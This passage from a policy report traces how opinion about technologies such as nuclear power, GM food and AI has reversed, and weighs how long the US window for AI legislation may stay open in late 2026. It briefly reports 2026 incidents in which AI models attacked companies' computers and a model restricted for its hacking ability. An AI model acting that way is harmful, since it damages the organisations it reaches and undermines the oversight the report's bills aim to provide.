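Evidence from newspapers is less favourable to the idea. Cook, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012), in *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's*, expected to find that people stayed in the news for less and less time. They searched more than 60 million news articles, dating from 1895 onward, for personal names. They measured how long each person's fame lasted by the spike in mentions around their busiest week and by the longest period without a seven-day gap in mentions. Fame became somewhat shorter in the early twentieth century, perhaps because of the telegraph and telephone. From 1940 to 2010 it did not get shorter for the typical person, and it slowly lengthened for the most famous.

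These results don't contradict the Twitter figures. Cook and colleagues measured in weeks, so they could not have detected a fall from 17.5 to 11.9 hours, and their data end before the Twitter data begin. Both findings could be true if minor topics now pass more quickly while major ones last as long as before.

Research on big stories fits that reading. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) examines 98 "media storms", or sudden bursts of heavy coverage. Coverage typically peaks within three days, falls steadily until the tenth day and then fades much more slowly. Storm stories last far longer than ordinary ones. A dispute over a technology probably resembles a media storm more than a hashtag.

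Brannon and Roy (2024), in *The speed of news in Twitter (X) versus radio*, compared 1,694 news events from 2019 to 2021 on Twitter and American talk radio. News rose and faded faster on Twitter, and outrage there was also shorter-lived. Covid was an exception in the spring of 2020, when ordinary Twitter users kept discussing it because they were talking about their own lives more than about particular news stories. This fits Downs's view that attention fades fastest from problems that most people don't suffer from themselves. The study compared two media over the same period, so its results would imply that attention has sped up overall only if audiences moved from radio to Twitter.

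Newspapers may also have become quicker to sound alarmed. Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises* (2024) describes a study by Stefan Geiß and colleagues, who found more than 1,000 crises that set off major waves of news in *The Times* of London from 1785 to 2020, about four a year. These crises have become somewhat more frequent and now tend to cluster, but the use of crisis language has grown much more than the number of crises. A count of alarmed articles could therefore show a stronger reversal today than in 1970 even if opinion had changed by the same amount.

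### Faster topics, steadier tone

Faster turnover of topics need not mean faster reversals, because a hashtag leaves the top 50 when people lose interest in it, while tone changes only when people start saying something different about the same subject.

The best test comes from news about the economy. *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (Rocha, 2026) analysed a daily index of tone in 24 American newspapers from January 1980 to October 2025. A program scored the articles by their words. Average tone stayed about the same, but daily tone crossed its average less often, on about 47% of days early in the period and about 35% by the end. A typical run on one side of the average therefore lengthened from about 2.1 days to 2.9. Bursts of very negative news tended to last longer than bursts of very positive news.

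Those changes concern days and weeks. Over periods of several months to a year and a half, Rocha found no clear change in how long tone persisted. Opinion about technology reverses at least that slowly, so his results give no reason to expect reversals to speed up. However, he studied economic news and could not separate changes in the media from changes in the economy itself.

Coverage of AI suggests the same thing, since it grew greatly after ChatGPT without a clear reversal of tone. Governments did change their positions on AI quickly, but elites had dropped their alarm about automation almost as quickly in the 1960s, long before the internet. People may overestimate how fast opinions and tastes change. Scientific American describes a study by Leroi of Imperial College London and colleagues, who found that modern culture changes about as fast as many animal populations evolve, which is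 much slower than most people think.

### Why these cases cannot show how often opinion reverses

Most of the cases in the table were included because opinion reversed or because prominent people feared that it would. They can show how long a reversal takes once it happens, but not how likely one is, since the table doesn't show how many technologies never had a reversal.

Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) complained in *Washington* that scholars and journalists can point to successful changes of frame, such as the phrase "partial birth abortion", but "we have no baseline" for how common they are. To get one, Berry and colleagues studied 98 issues on which interest groups were active in Washington, carried out more than 300 interviews, and checked again 18 to 24 months later. They found that full or partial reframing was "exceedingly rare".

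This is strong evidence that an issue picked without regard to its outcome will probably look the same two years later, but weaker evidence about longer periods. Governments' two swings on AI would fit inside two years, and scientists' first alarm about recombinant DNA and the end of the automation debate might too. But a researcher who studied nuclear power for any two years between 1955 and 1970 might have concluded that nothing was happening. The successive antinuclear arguments also showed that a new frame is not quite the same as a change of tone.

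Baumgartner and Leech (2001) found that most issues in a random sample of 137 attracted little lobbying. Scholars who pick the issues they have heard of therefore study unusual ones.

No comparable random sample exists for technologies, but the 2010 Eurobarometer survey comes closer to one than a list of famous disputes does. *Europeans and biotechnology in 2010*, by Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, reported what Europeans expected of eight technologies, several of which had never caused a mass controversy. The figures below are from a summary by the news site Nanowerk. The last column combines people who expected a technology to make life worse with people who expected no effect.

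| Technology | Optimistic | Don't know | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar energy | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| Wind energy | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Computers and information technology | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| Brain and cognitive enhancement | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Biotechnology | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| Space exploration | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| Nanotechnology | 41% | 40% | 19% |
| Nuclear energy | 39% | 13% | 48% |

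The last column is an upper limit for pessimists, so optimists outnumbered them for seven of the eight technologies. It is unclear whether optimists outnumbered pessimists on nuclear energy, but optimism about it was rising in 2010, a year before the Fukushima accident.

Solar and wind energy are the clearest cases of technologies keeping a good reputation, since optimism about both was very high and still growing. Medical biotechnology kept its support through the European fight over GM food. Computers are a less certain case because they were almost as popular as wind power in 2010 but had caused alarm in the 1960s. Opinion of biotechnology and nanotechnology slipped in 2010, as more people expected them to make things worse, but the share of supporters held steady. Small dips like these are common and seldom become reversals.

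The eight technologies in the survey are enough to show that a technology's turn for the worse is not inevitable. But eight technologies that researchers chose can't establish a rate, and one survey can't show what people thought in earlier decades.

Selection probably distorts the lengths of reversals as well as their frequency. People are more likely to call a sudden change a reversal than a drift over forty years, so the table may contain too many fast cases. It also matters how unfinished cases are counted. European hostility to GM food had lasted at least eleven years by 2010, and no later survey in this report shows it ending, so its full length is unknown. An average based only on views that have already turned back would leave it out and make bad reputations look shorter-lived than they are.

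## What caused the reversals

The six most common explanations for why opinion about a technology reverses are economic conditions, focusing events, organised groups that find new venues, disappointed promises, money and careers newly at stake, and competition from other issues. Each fits at least one of the cases, but none fits them all. Dates rule out some of them, because an event can't have caused an earlier change.

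### Three Mile Island and the order of events

The press, the utilities and the public turned away from nuclear power at different times, so each possible cause of its decline has to be checked against three dates. Popular accounts usually begin with the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* quotes a 2006 magazine article that calls this explanation the "received wisdom", and Poberejsky and Gex still defend it.

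| Possible cause | Date | Press turns, early 1970s | Last reactor order, 1978 | Lasting public majority against, early to mid-1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents reach courts and licensing hearings | 1960s to 1971 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Growth in electricity demand slows | After 1973 | Probably too late | Possible | Possible |
| Fire at Browns Ferry | 1975 | Too late | Possible | Possible |
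| Three Mile Island | 1979 | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| Chernobyl | 1986 | Too late | Too late | Probably too late |

"Possible" means only that the timing doesn't rule out the cause. The date for the press is also uncertain. Lawsuits and hostile coverage grew at about the same time, and the coverage may have helped the opponents as much as they influenced it.

The accident could still have contributed to the roughly 60% of cancellations that came after it, since a utility might order a reactor in 1973 and not cancel it until the 1980s. Hultman and Koomey (2013) warn against attributing swings in support to accidents, including Fukushima, but agree that worry about safety turned Americans against new plants.

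The evidence that the Three Mile Island accident changed opinion is strongest for the public. By January 1980, supporters of building more nuclear plants had lost a little over half of the lead they held before the accident. The accident may not be the only cause, because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened about two weeks earlier. Its makers evidently thought enough people were already afraid of reactors to draw an audience.

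### What focusing events do

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard account of focusing events in his book *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, is concentrated in one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. Officials and companies usually learn of a problem first and can decide how to describe it, but they lose that head start when an event is sudden.

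Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using newspaper coverage and testimony to Congress. He found that an event's effect depends heavily on who is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, so Congress mostly discussed relief money. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the next year.

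The European dispute over GM food fits this account well. The most important event was the British announcement about mad cow disease, and Greenpeace was ready when GM soybeans arrived that autumn. But the announcement can only have sped up a fall in optimism about biotechnology that had begun years earlier. Other cases fit less well, since no accident prompted scientists' alarm about recombinant DNA, and accidents with nanotechnology products alarmed hardly anyone.

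An event can also change what people tell pollsters without changing what they think. *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) describes John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's theory that people hold opposing considerations on most issues and answer with whichever comes to mind. This would explain why support for nuclear power dropped after Three Mile Island and largely recovered within months, while beliefs about safety barely changed.

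The release of ChatGPT in 2022 is a borderline case. It caused no immediate harm, but it was sudden, and it showed officials and the public at the same time what AI could do. Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the following months and, unlike the first reaction to Three Mile Island, has not faded, probably in part because people kept encountering AI at work and in the news.

### Opponents, venues and blame

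Baumgartner and Jones's explanation, that critics win by finding an institution willing to hear them, fits nuclear power and GM food best. GM food offers a rough comparison, because Americans and Europeans received the same soybeans but European opponents had many more places to appeal. Policy diverged sharply, but opinion diverged less, since most Americans still called GM food unsafe in 2015. Access to these institutions seems to affect what opponents can achieve more than it affects how hostile people are to the technology.

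Critics also need someone to blame. Guber and Bosso draw on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who argued in 1989 that a bad condition becomes a public problem only when people believe human action caused it and can fix it. Rachel Carson supplied such a "causal story" when she traced wildlife deaths to insecticides. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, in New York State, did the same when they blamed birth defects on waste buried under their homes.

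The automation debate was largely about whether machines or weak spending caused unemployment. Once the weak-spending explanation prevailed, people could still worry about unemployment, but they had no reason to worry about automation.

New venues explain little about the other cases. The Cambridge city council gave critics of recombinant DNA a hearing and then adopted nearly the same rules as the NIH. The company leaders who warned about AI in 2023 didn't need a new venue, because heads of government were already inviting them to meetings. Local ballots on data centres gave opponents a new venue in 2026, but by then the public had been more concerned than excited about AI for at least five years.

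### Economic conditions

The economy best explains why the alarm about automation ended. People blamed machines while unemployment was high and mostly stopped when it fell.

The economy explains alarm about growth much less well, which spread in the prosperous years between 1965 and 1972. The oil embargo and recession that followed seemed at first to confirm *The Limits to Growth*, but by April 1976 speakers at the Club of Rome's meeting were calling for more growth as a cure for poverty. If the same hard times can push opinion both ways within two years, they can't by themselves explain either move. Scientists' changes of mind about recombinant DNA had no visible connection with the economy, and Europeans turned against GM food while their economies were growing.

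Prices may matter more than recessions. Guber and Bosso note that Americans want to protect the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge from drilling and also want more secure supplies of energy. When fuel becomes expensive or scarce, people can put energy first without changing their minds about either goal. This probably explains much of the recent return of support for nuclear power, which is strongest among people worried about energy.

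### Promises that bring in money and create obligations

A new technology has to attract money before anyone can show that it works. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how forecasts help it do so. The Expectations Network, which scholars in the field set up in 2002, notes that early claims are often far out of proportion to what follows. Even so, a forecast people believe changes how they act, an effect that *Comparing technological hype cycles*, by Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, calls the "performative force" of expectations.

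In 1993, Harro van Lente described the process as a cycle. Promoters make a broad promise, which attracts interest and support. The promise becomes a burden as funders, users and regulators turn it into requirements, such as a working product by a certain date, and judge progress against them. The promoters then strengthen the promise, qualify it or withdraw it.

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) followed one such promise, xenotransplantation (the transplanting of animal organs into people), through interviews with researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives. In the early 1990s, scientists learned to give pigs human genes that might hide their organs from the human immune system, and a British company expected to start trials on people in 1996. The genes were meant to stop hyperacute rejection, in which the body attacks a foreign organ at once. Researchers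 expected the organs to behave much like human ones after that, but they ran into further immune barriers. Kidney patients' associations, which had pushed hard for the treatment, lowered their hopes when they learned of these barriers.

The nuclear industry promised that reactors would be safe and cheap. Both promises were measurable, so accidents and rising costs could discredit the industry. Clinton's promise that nanotechnology would bring "the next industrial revolution" had no deadline and no test, so nobody could show that it had failed.

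Disappointment with one product does not necessarily spread to the whole field. Ruef and Markard argued in 2010 that expectations of a particular project change quickly, expectations of a broad field last longer, and ideas about a technology's place in society last longest. This fits European opinion in 2010, when most Europeans rejected GM food but still expected biotechnology to improve life. Brown, also writing about biotechnology, described researchers as buffeted between awe and loathing, though he allowed that this might be exaggerated.

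### The hype cycle and its critics

The best-known chart of promise and disappointment is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn drew in 1995 at the consulting firm Gartner. Expectations rise steeply after a trigger to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner publishes new charts every year, marking where each technology sits on the curve. Gartner (2003) told clients that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through this pattern.

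Gartner's records don't support the claim that technologies usually follow the hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed every chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 for his article *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). In a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, he concluded that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle, and that people think it does because they remember the technologies that were overpraised and later succeeded. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for the pattern in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies.

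The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which extends Mullany's work, estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. If the four in ten that do recover make up a fifth of all breakthrough technologies, then about half of all breakthrough technologies fall into the trough. The other half are widely adopted without a slump or never attract much excitement. This is a rough calculation because it treats recovery and widespread use as the same thing.

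Another weakness of Gartner's data as a test is that analysts place the dots by judgement, after long arguments with colleagues, so the charts record what analysts believed about a technology's progress. Brown and Michael point out a similar circularity in the common story of optimism followed by disappointment. People treat high hopes as a sign that a technology is young, and then cite its youth to explain the high hopes.

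The 2003 chart also combines salience and tone. Its vertical axis is labelled "visibility", but one part of the curve is marked as positive hype and another as negative hype. The trough could therefore include both technologies that nobody mentions and technologies that everybody criticises.

AI shows why disappointment and alarm need separate explanations. In 2020, Cross's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* reported that many people felt AI had failed to deliver, although the accounting firm PwC expected it to add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030. ChatGPT appeared about two years later. In August 2024, Gartner put generative AI, which produces text and images, past its peak of hype, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting 'Trough of Disillusionment'*. That month, Goldman's *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* called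 the decline painful but not a bad thing.

Alarm about AI rose in 2023 and 2026, after AI systems did more than people had expected. Neither disappointment produced alarm, and disappointment can even calm people, because a machine that doesn't work can't take over. The automation scare faded partly because Detroit's robots turned out to be less capable than people had feared. Expectations of AI remain high. Gartner now reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that more than 60% expect to do so within two years.

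### Money and careers

Once people receive funding for a technology, they have a reason to keep making promises about it. One biotechnology researcher told Brown and Michael that "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael add that entrepreneurs gain from a rising share price long before they have to deliver anything, while investors, patients and the public bear most of the consequences of failure. They also found that people who do the experiments know how uncertain the results are, while people who only use the results tend to be more confident. A scientist who starts a company can be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors without feeling any contradiction.

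Money may have contributed to scientists' retreat from alarm over recombinant DNA, since Stanford applied for its patent and Boyer founded Genentech before most scientists had become calm. But Curtiss, who had no obvious financial motive, reached the same conclusion. Altman dropped his call for a licensing agency while his company was raising ever larger sums. The timing doesn't show which motive led him to do so, because his company's interests and his stated worry about American leadership both favored the change.

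Nuclear power is the clearest counterexample. Governments and firms had spent billions of dollars on it, but its backers couldn't keep press coverage favorable.

### Competition from other issues

Some scholars think issues compete for a fixed amount of attention, so one can gain attention only if another loses it. Zhu called this a "zero-sum theory" in 1992. Vietnam and civil rights did take over much of the space automation had occupied in American debate.

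The evidence for crowding out depends on which issues compete. Economic news and wars displaced environmental coverage on Swedish television in times of crisis. But environmental issues did not displace one another. On the main public news programme between 1961 and 2010, more coverage of one went with more coverage of the others. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* notes that most research on such competition deals with the mass media, and studies citizens instead, using repeated interviews with the same Belgians. Their environmental concern declined.

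Something similar may happen inside campaigning organisations. Critics accused American environmental groups of abandoning subjects such as biodiversity for climate change. Boscarino (2015), in *Paving the way or crowding out?*, used the groups' websites, accounts and interviews to check this, and found that climate change had moved to the top of their agendas. That alone doesn't prove that the groups did less about other subjects.

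Competition from other issues can explain why people stop talking about a technology, but not why they come to like it more. In the 1970s, for example, Americans paid less attention to pollution but did not come to think it less serious. Competition also doesn't explain why governments stopped stressing AI safety in 2025, because they were still talking about AI, but as a race.

### New speakers or changed minds

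Tone can reverse without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten people write about a technology, seven in favour and three against, which gives a tone of +0.4. If four of the supporters lose interest and stop writing, and four new critics start, the tone falls to −0.4.

Most of the change in Western debate over growth seems to have come from new people replacing old ones, because few of those who promised abundance in the 1960s later predicted collapse. Elections produced much of the change in official statements on AI in 2025 and 2026. Researchers can distinguish replacement from changes of mind only by following individuals, such as Curtiss on recombinant DNA or Hinton on how soon AI will surpass people. The counts of nuclear coverage in the press don't identify the journalists, so they can't show whether reporters turned hostile or hostile reporters replaced them.

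Some of the xenotransplantation researchers Brown and Michael interviewed had lowered their own hopes. A kidney surgeon also agreed with the interviewer that many people had become depressed and left the field, and another researcher thought that any revival would need "a new set of people". These interviews took place years later, and Brown and Michael warn that people tend to revise their memories of old expectations to fit how things turned out, so statements made at the time are better evidence.

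### When the facts changed

A change of opinion may also be a sensible response to new evidence. If so, the evidence should come before the change and persuade people who had reasons to resist it. The reversal on recombinant DNA meets both conditions fairly well. Curtiss, who had demanded tighter limits, gave up that position after his own experiments. But scientists had grown confident by 1977, two years before Martin and Rowe's test on mice, so part of their confidence came before the evidence.

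Nanotechnology officials also learned from new facts, when toxicologists shifted their concern from grey goo to the dangers of particles. The Club of Rome's retreat is harder to attribute to new facts. Its leaders had moved towards their critics by 1974, well before the large additions to known oil reserves, so argument and politics must have persuaded them.

After mad cow disease, European shoppers were wary of official assurances, so it was reasonable for them to distrust assurances about GM food, even if the crops were safe. They were not responding to the evidence on GM food itself, since supermarkets went on removing it after the Royal Society had found Pusztai's experiments flawed.

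Of all the reversals, learning explains governments' turn from alarm to promise on AI in 2025 least well. No finding between the Bletchley and Paris summits showed that advanced AI was safer than people had feared. The warnings had mostly concerned more powerful systems still to come, so a year without a catastrophe did little to answer them. Learning better explains the turn back in 2026. Anthropic had restricted a model because of its hacking ability before Trump signed his order, and the AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham before his appeal.

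| Reversal | Strongest cause | Other likely causes | Ruled out, or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, elites to calm | Economic conditions | Vietnam and civil rights | Focusing events |
| Growth, elites to alarm | New speakers | Visible pollution | Oil embargo and recession |
| Nuclear power, press to alarm | New venues | Disappointed promises | Three Mile Island |
| Nuclear power, public to alarm | Disappointed promises | Three Mile Island, years of hostile coverage | Chernobyl |
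| Recombinant DNA, scientists to alarm | A new technique | None clear | Accidents |
| Recombinant DNA, scientists to calm | New evidence | Money and careers | The 1979 mouse test |
| GM food, European public to alarm | New venues and mad cow disease | Disappointed trust in officials | Pusztai's interview |
| AI, governments to alarm, 2023 | New evidence of what AI can do | Warnings from company leaders | Disappointed promises |
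| AI, governments to promise, 2025 | New speakers | Money, rivalry with China | Evidence that AI was safer |

These verdicts are judgements, because nine reversals are too few to measure how much each cause mattered. They are enough, though, to show that some popular explanations fail. Money and careers appear only alongside shifts towards calm or optimism, as expected, since firms pay people to promote a technology more often than to warn against it. But that pressure did not stop governments from growing alarmed again in 2026, while companies were spending more on AI than ever.

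## What the record predicts for AI concern and AI laws

Governments are worried about AI again, and Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with several AI bills to choose from. How long they have to pass one depends partly on how long the worry lasts. Downs expected attention to fade from a problem that hurts only a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and has stopped being exciting. AI clearly meets the second condition, but it is less clear that it hurts only a minority or has stopped being exciting.

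### Few people have suffered from AI so far

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, but in 2026 hardly any named unemployment as the country's biggest problem. The victims of that summer's incidents were mainly companies whose computers AI models had attacked. The pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the things that drove votes, as Downs would have predicted for a problem that few people suffer from.

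Electricity bills are the main evidence on the other side. Nearly every household pays one, and most long-settled residents told Consumer Reports that theirs had risen. Data centres are only one cause, but voters blame them. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the midterm results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

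Loss of control over AI fits Downs's description badly. He was thinking of problems that hurt a minority now, such as the poor, whereas loss of control has hurt nobody yet and would hurt everyone. Nuclear power is the closest earlier case. American reactors had hurt very few people by 1978, when most Americans first opposed having one nearby, and most still opposed it in 2026. So a technology can stay unpopular for decades with few victims, although people did not talk about reactors constantly during those years.

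### Users and companies benefit

People who use a chatbot every day have a reason to put up with its drawbacks, as drivers put up with smog. The companies have more at stake, and analysts expected their AI spending to stay strong in 2027 despite the election (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

Some of that money goes into politics. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants a single federal law to override state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Yet AI-focused groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million on the midterms, while groups that want tighter rules spent $44.4 million. Two of the groups that want tighter rules targeted eleven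 candidates, all of whom lost. Voters were turning against Republicans anyway, so the losses are weak evidence that the money worked. The gifts to Leading the Future were much larger than the industry side's recorded spending, which suggests that the network has money left for later campaigns.

Downs assumed that those who benefit from a problem would resist a solution, but many AI companies say they want one. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). But a company that helps to write a law can weaken it. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*,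 judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House. He thought the policy window felt "wide open" and that a law like Anthropic's could close it. Policy windows often close because the problem seems to have been fixed.

### Incidents, new models and boredom

The strongest reason to expect concern to last is that AI keeps making news. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, ARI and other advocacy groups cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblowers as grounds for binding rules. The policy debate can also shift without an accident. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) dates a remarkable shift to April, when Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do. Companies release new models every few months, so there will be more announcements like this.

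Last time, however, governments became less worried even though models kept improving. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the European Union rushed in 2023 to extend its AI Act to generative AI. By 2025 the American government was opposing state AI laws, and the international AI summits were about investment. Officials seem to pay attention to improving models only when they can see an effect, such as a software break-in. Break-ins are also dull to watch on television, and each may have to be worse than the last to keep an audience's attention.

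Data centres are much easier to see. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. But a town that blocks a data centre has solved its own problem. The journalist Casey Newton pointed out that the companies can build in another state or country, so anger about data centres could fade without producing any rule about what the models do.

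AI is least likely to have the last of Downs's three features, because it shows no sign of becoming dull. Attention to AI will probably fall from its late-2026 level and then revive, as in his post-problem stage but more often.

### How long earlier windows stayed open

Policy windows have no official opening date, so the table measures each one from the first bill, hearing or government declaration that aimed at a law or binding rule to the last major law or the point where officials gave up. The last column applies each length to AI, assuming its current window opened in April 2026.

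| Window | Dates | Length | Result | The same length from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, United States | January 1970 to October 1976 | 81 months | A series of major laws | January 2033 |
| GM food, European Union | June 1999 to September 2003 | 51 months | Labelling and tracing rules | July 2030 |
| Recombinant DNA, United States | April 1975 to October 1977 | 30 months | No law | October 2028 |
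| AI, United States | May 2023 to January 2025 | 20 months | An executive order | December 2027 |
| Nanotechnology, United States | September 2002 to December 2003 | 15 months | A research law | July 2027 |

The range is too wide for a forecast, but three of the five dates fall before the presidential election of November 2028. The shortest window, from the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, is the least relevant because the Act authorised $3.7 billion over four years and restricted nobody, so it had few opponents.

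The environmental laws of the 1970s are the most instructive precedent. President Richard Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act on 1 January 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened that December. Congress passed laws on air in 1970, water in 1972, endangered species in 1973, drinking water in 1974, and toxic chemicals and waste in 1976. Most of them passed after the public had stopped naming pollution as a top problem, but Americans still told pollsters it was serious, and Congress had committees and specialists who kept working on it. Democrats controlled Congress throughout and a Republican was president, as will be the case in 2027.

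Nixon vetoed the Clean Water Act in 1972 because of its cost. Congress overrode him within about a day, with many Republicans joining the 52 to 12 Senate vote, and no AI bill has comparable support.

All five issues got as far as hearings or official action, so a list of them makes success look easier than it is. People have worried about social media for a decade without getting a strong law. Newton argues that the debate after 2016 never produced meaningful regulation from Congress and left judges and juries to deal with the platforms. Schiff also cites social media and says that Congress is still failing.

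### Laws, agencies and promises

| Instrument | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| EPA and its laws | 1970 | Still operating after more than 55 years |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | 1976 | Looser, but still in force in the 2020s |
| EU rules on GM crops | 2003 | Eased in 2026 for gene-edited plants, from 2028 |
| Nanotechnology act | 2003 | Funding provisions expired in 2008, but Congress went on paying for the programme |
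| Scientists' moratorium on recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Replaced by rules after seven months |
| Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | Revoked after less than 15 months |

Nixon created the EPA with a reorganisation order. It lasted because Congress then passed laws that gave it duties and allowed citizens to sue when it neglected them. In the early 1980s Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator cut its budget sharply, and the agency shrank but kept its powers.

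Creating an agency by law does not guarantee that it will survive. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology, but stopped funding the office in 1995, after Republicans won both houses. The law that created it was never repealed. The office wrote reports and did not regulate anyone, so few people outside Congress depended on it.

Agencies change more often than they disappear. Peters and Hogwood found that when governments create bodies at a peak of activity, they typically replace them later with new ones. The NIH committee that oversaw recombinant DNA research lasted until 2019, when the NIH renamed it and widened its remit. The British and American AI safety institutes have also survived under new names.

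The NIH guidelines were not a law, but they lasted because a university that ignored them could lose its grants. A voluntary promise, by contrast, holds while everyone who made it still wants the result, as the scientists did in 1974. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so each has a reason to do a little less than the others. ARI complained that the companies' commitments to openness reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The September 2026 Accord between Trump and the companies has the same weakness, and it also depends on a president who leaves office in January 2029.

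### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress has passed very little on AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, had one enacted law in June 2026. That law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent, including those made with AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to Trump's opposition to regulation.

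By early December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Stage | Summary published on 19 November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
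| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and liability for harm that models do to third parties |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

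The earlier, July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how an emergency power might work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An outside organisation that found such a risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, and would need a fresh finding to renew the order. The company could demand a hearing and go to court. The power would be effective only if the secretary, whom the president chooses, were willing to use it.

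The July bill also relied on a new under secretary whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticised this part of the bill. A hostile administration could leave the position empty.

Republican support has largely come with limits on state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republicans among the first five sponsors of the July bill, which would have stopped states from imposing new rules of the same kind. The revised bill dropped that provision, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it. Bullock called another 2026 bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The SAFE AI Act keeps state powers and has one Republican sponsor. Maloy praised it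 for leaving room for Utah's own safeguards in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so some Republicans may prefer to keep state powers.

### What the new Congress can do

Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will have to introduce all three in the new Congress, including the MONITOR Act, which Schiff has already introduced. Democrats will then control the committees and the timetable, but passing a law is much harder than using the powers that don't require Trump's agreement. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists these powers, which include investigating his administration and blocking his nominees in the Senate.

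On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might win as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of both houses, including 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so in practice a law needs his signature.

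Hashim predicted after the election that Congress would pass a frontier AI law in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America. He also thinks the approval step in Schiff's bill would in effect formalize the administration's current practice. That argument could plausibly win Trump over, but Trump's June order was voluntary and ruled out using it to create a licence. Democrats could also attach AI provisions to a spending bill he needs, a method Congress has often used to get a president to accept something he dislikes.

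### Eighteen months is a long time

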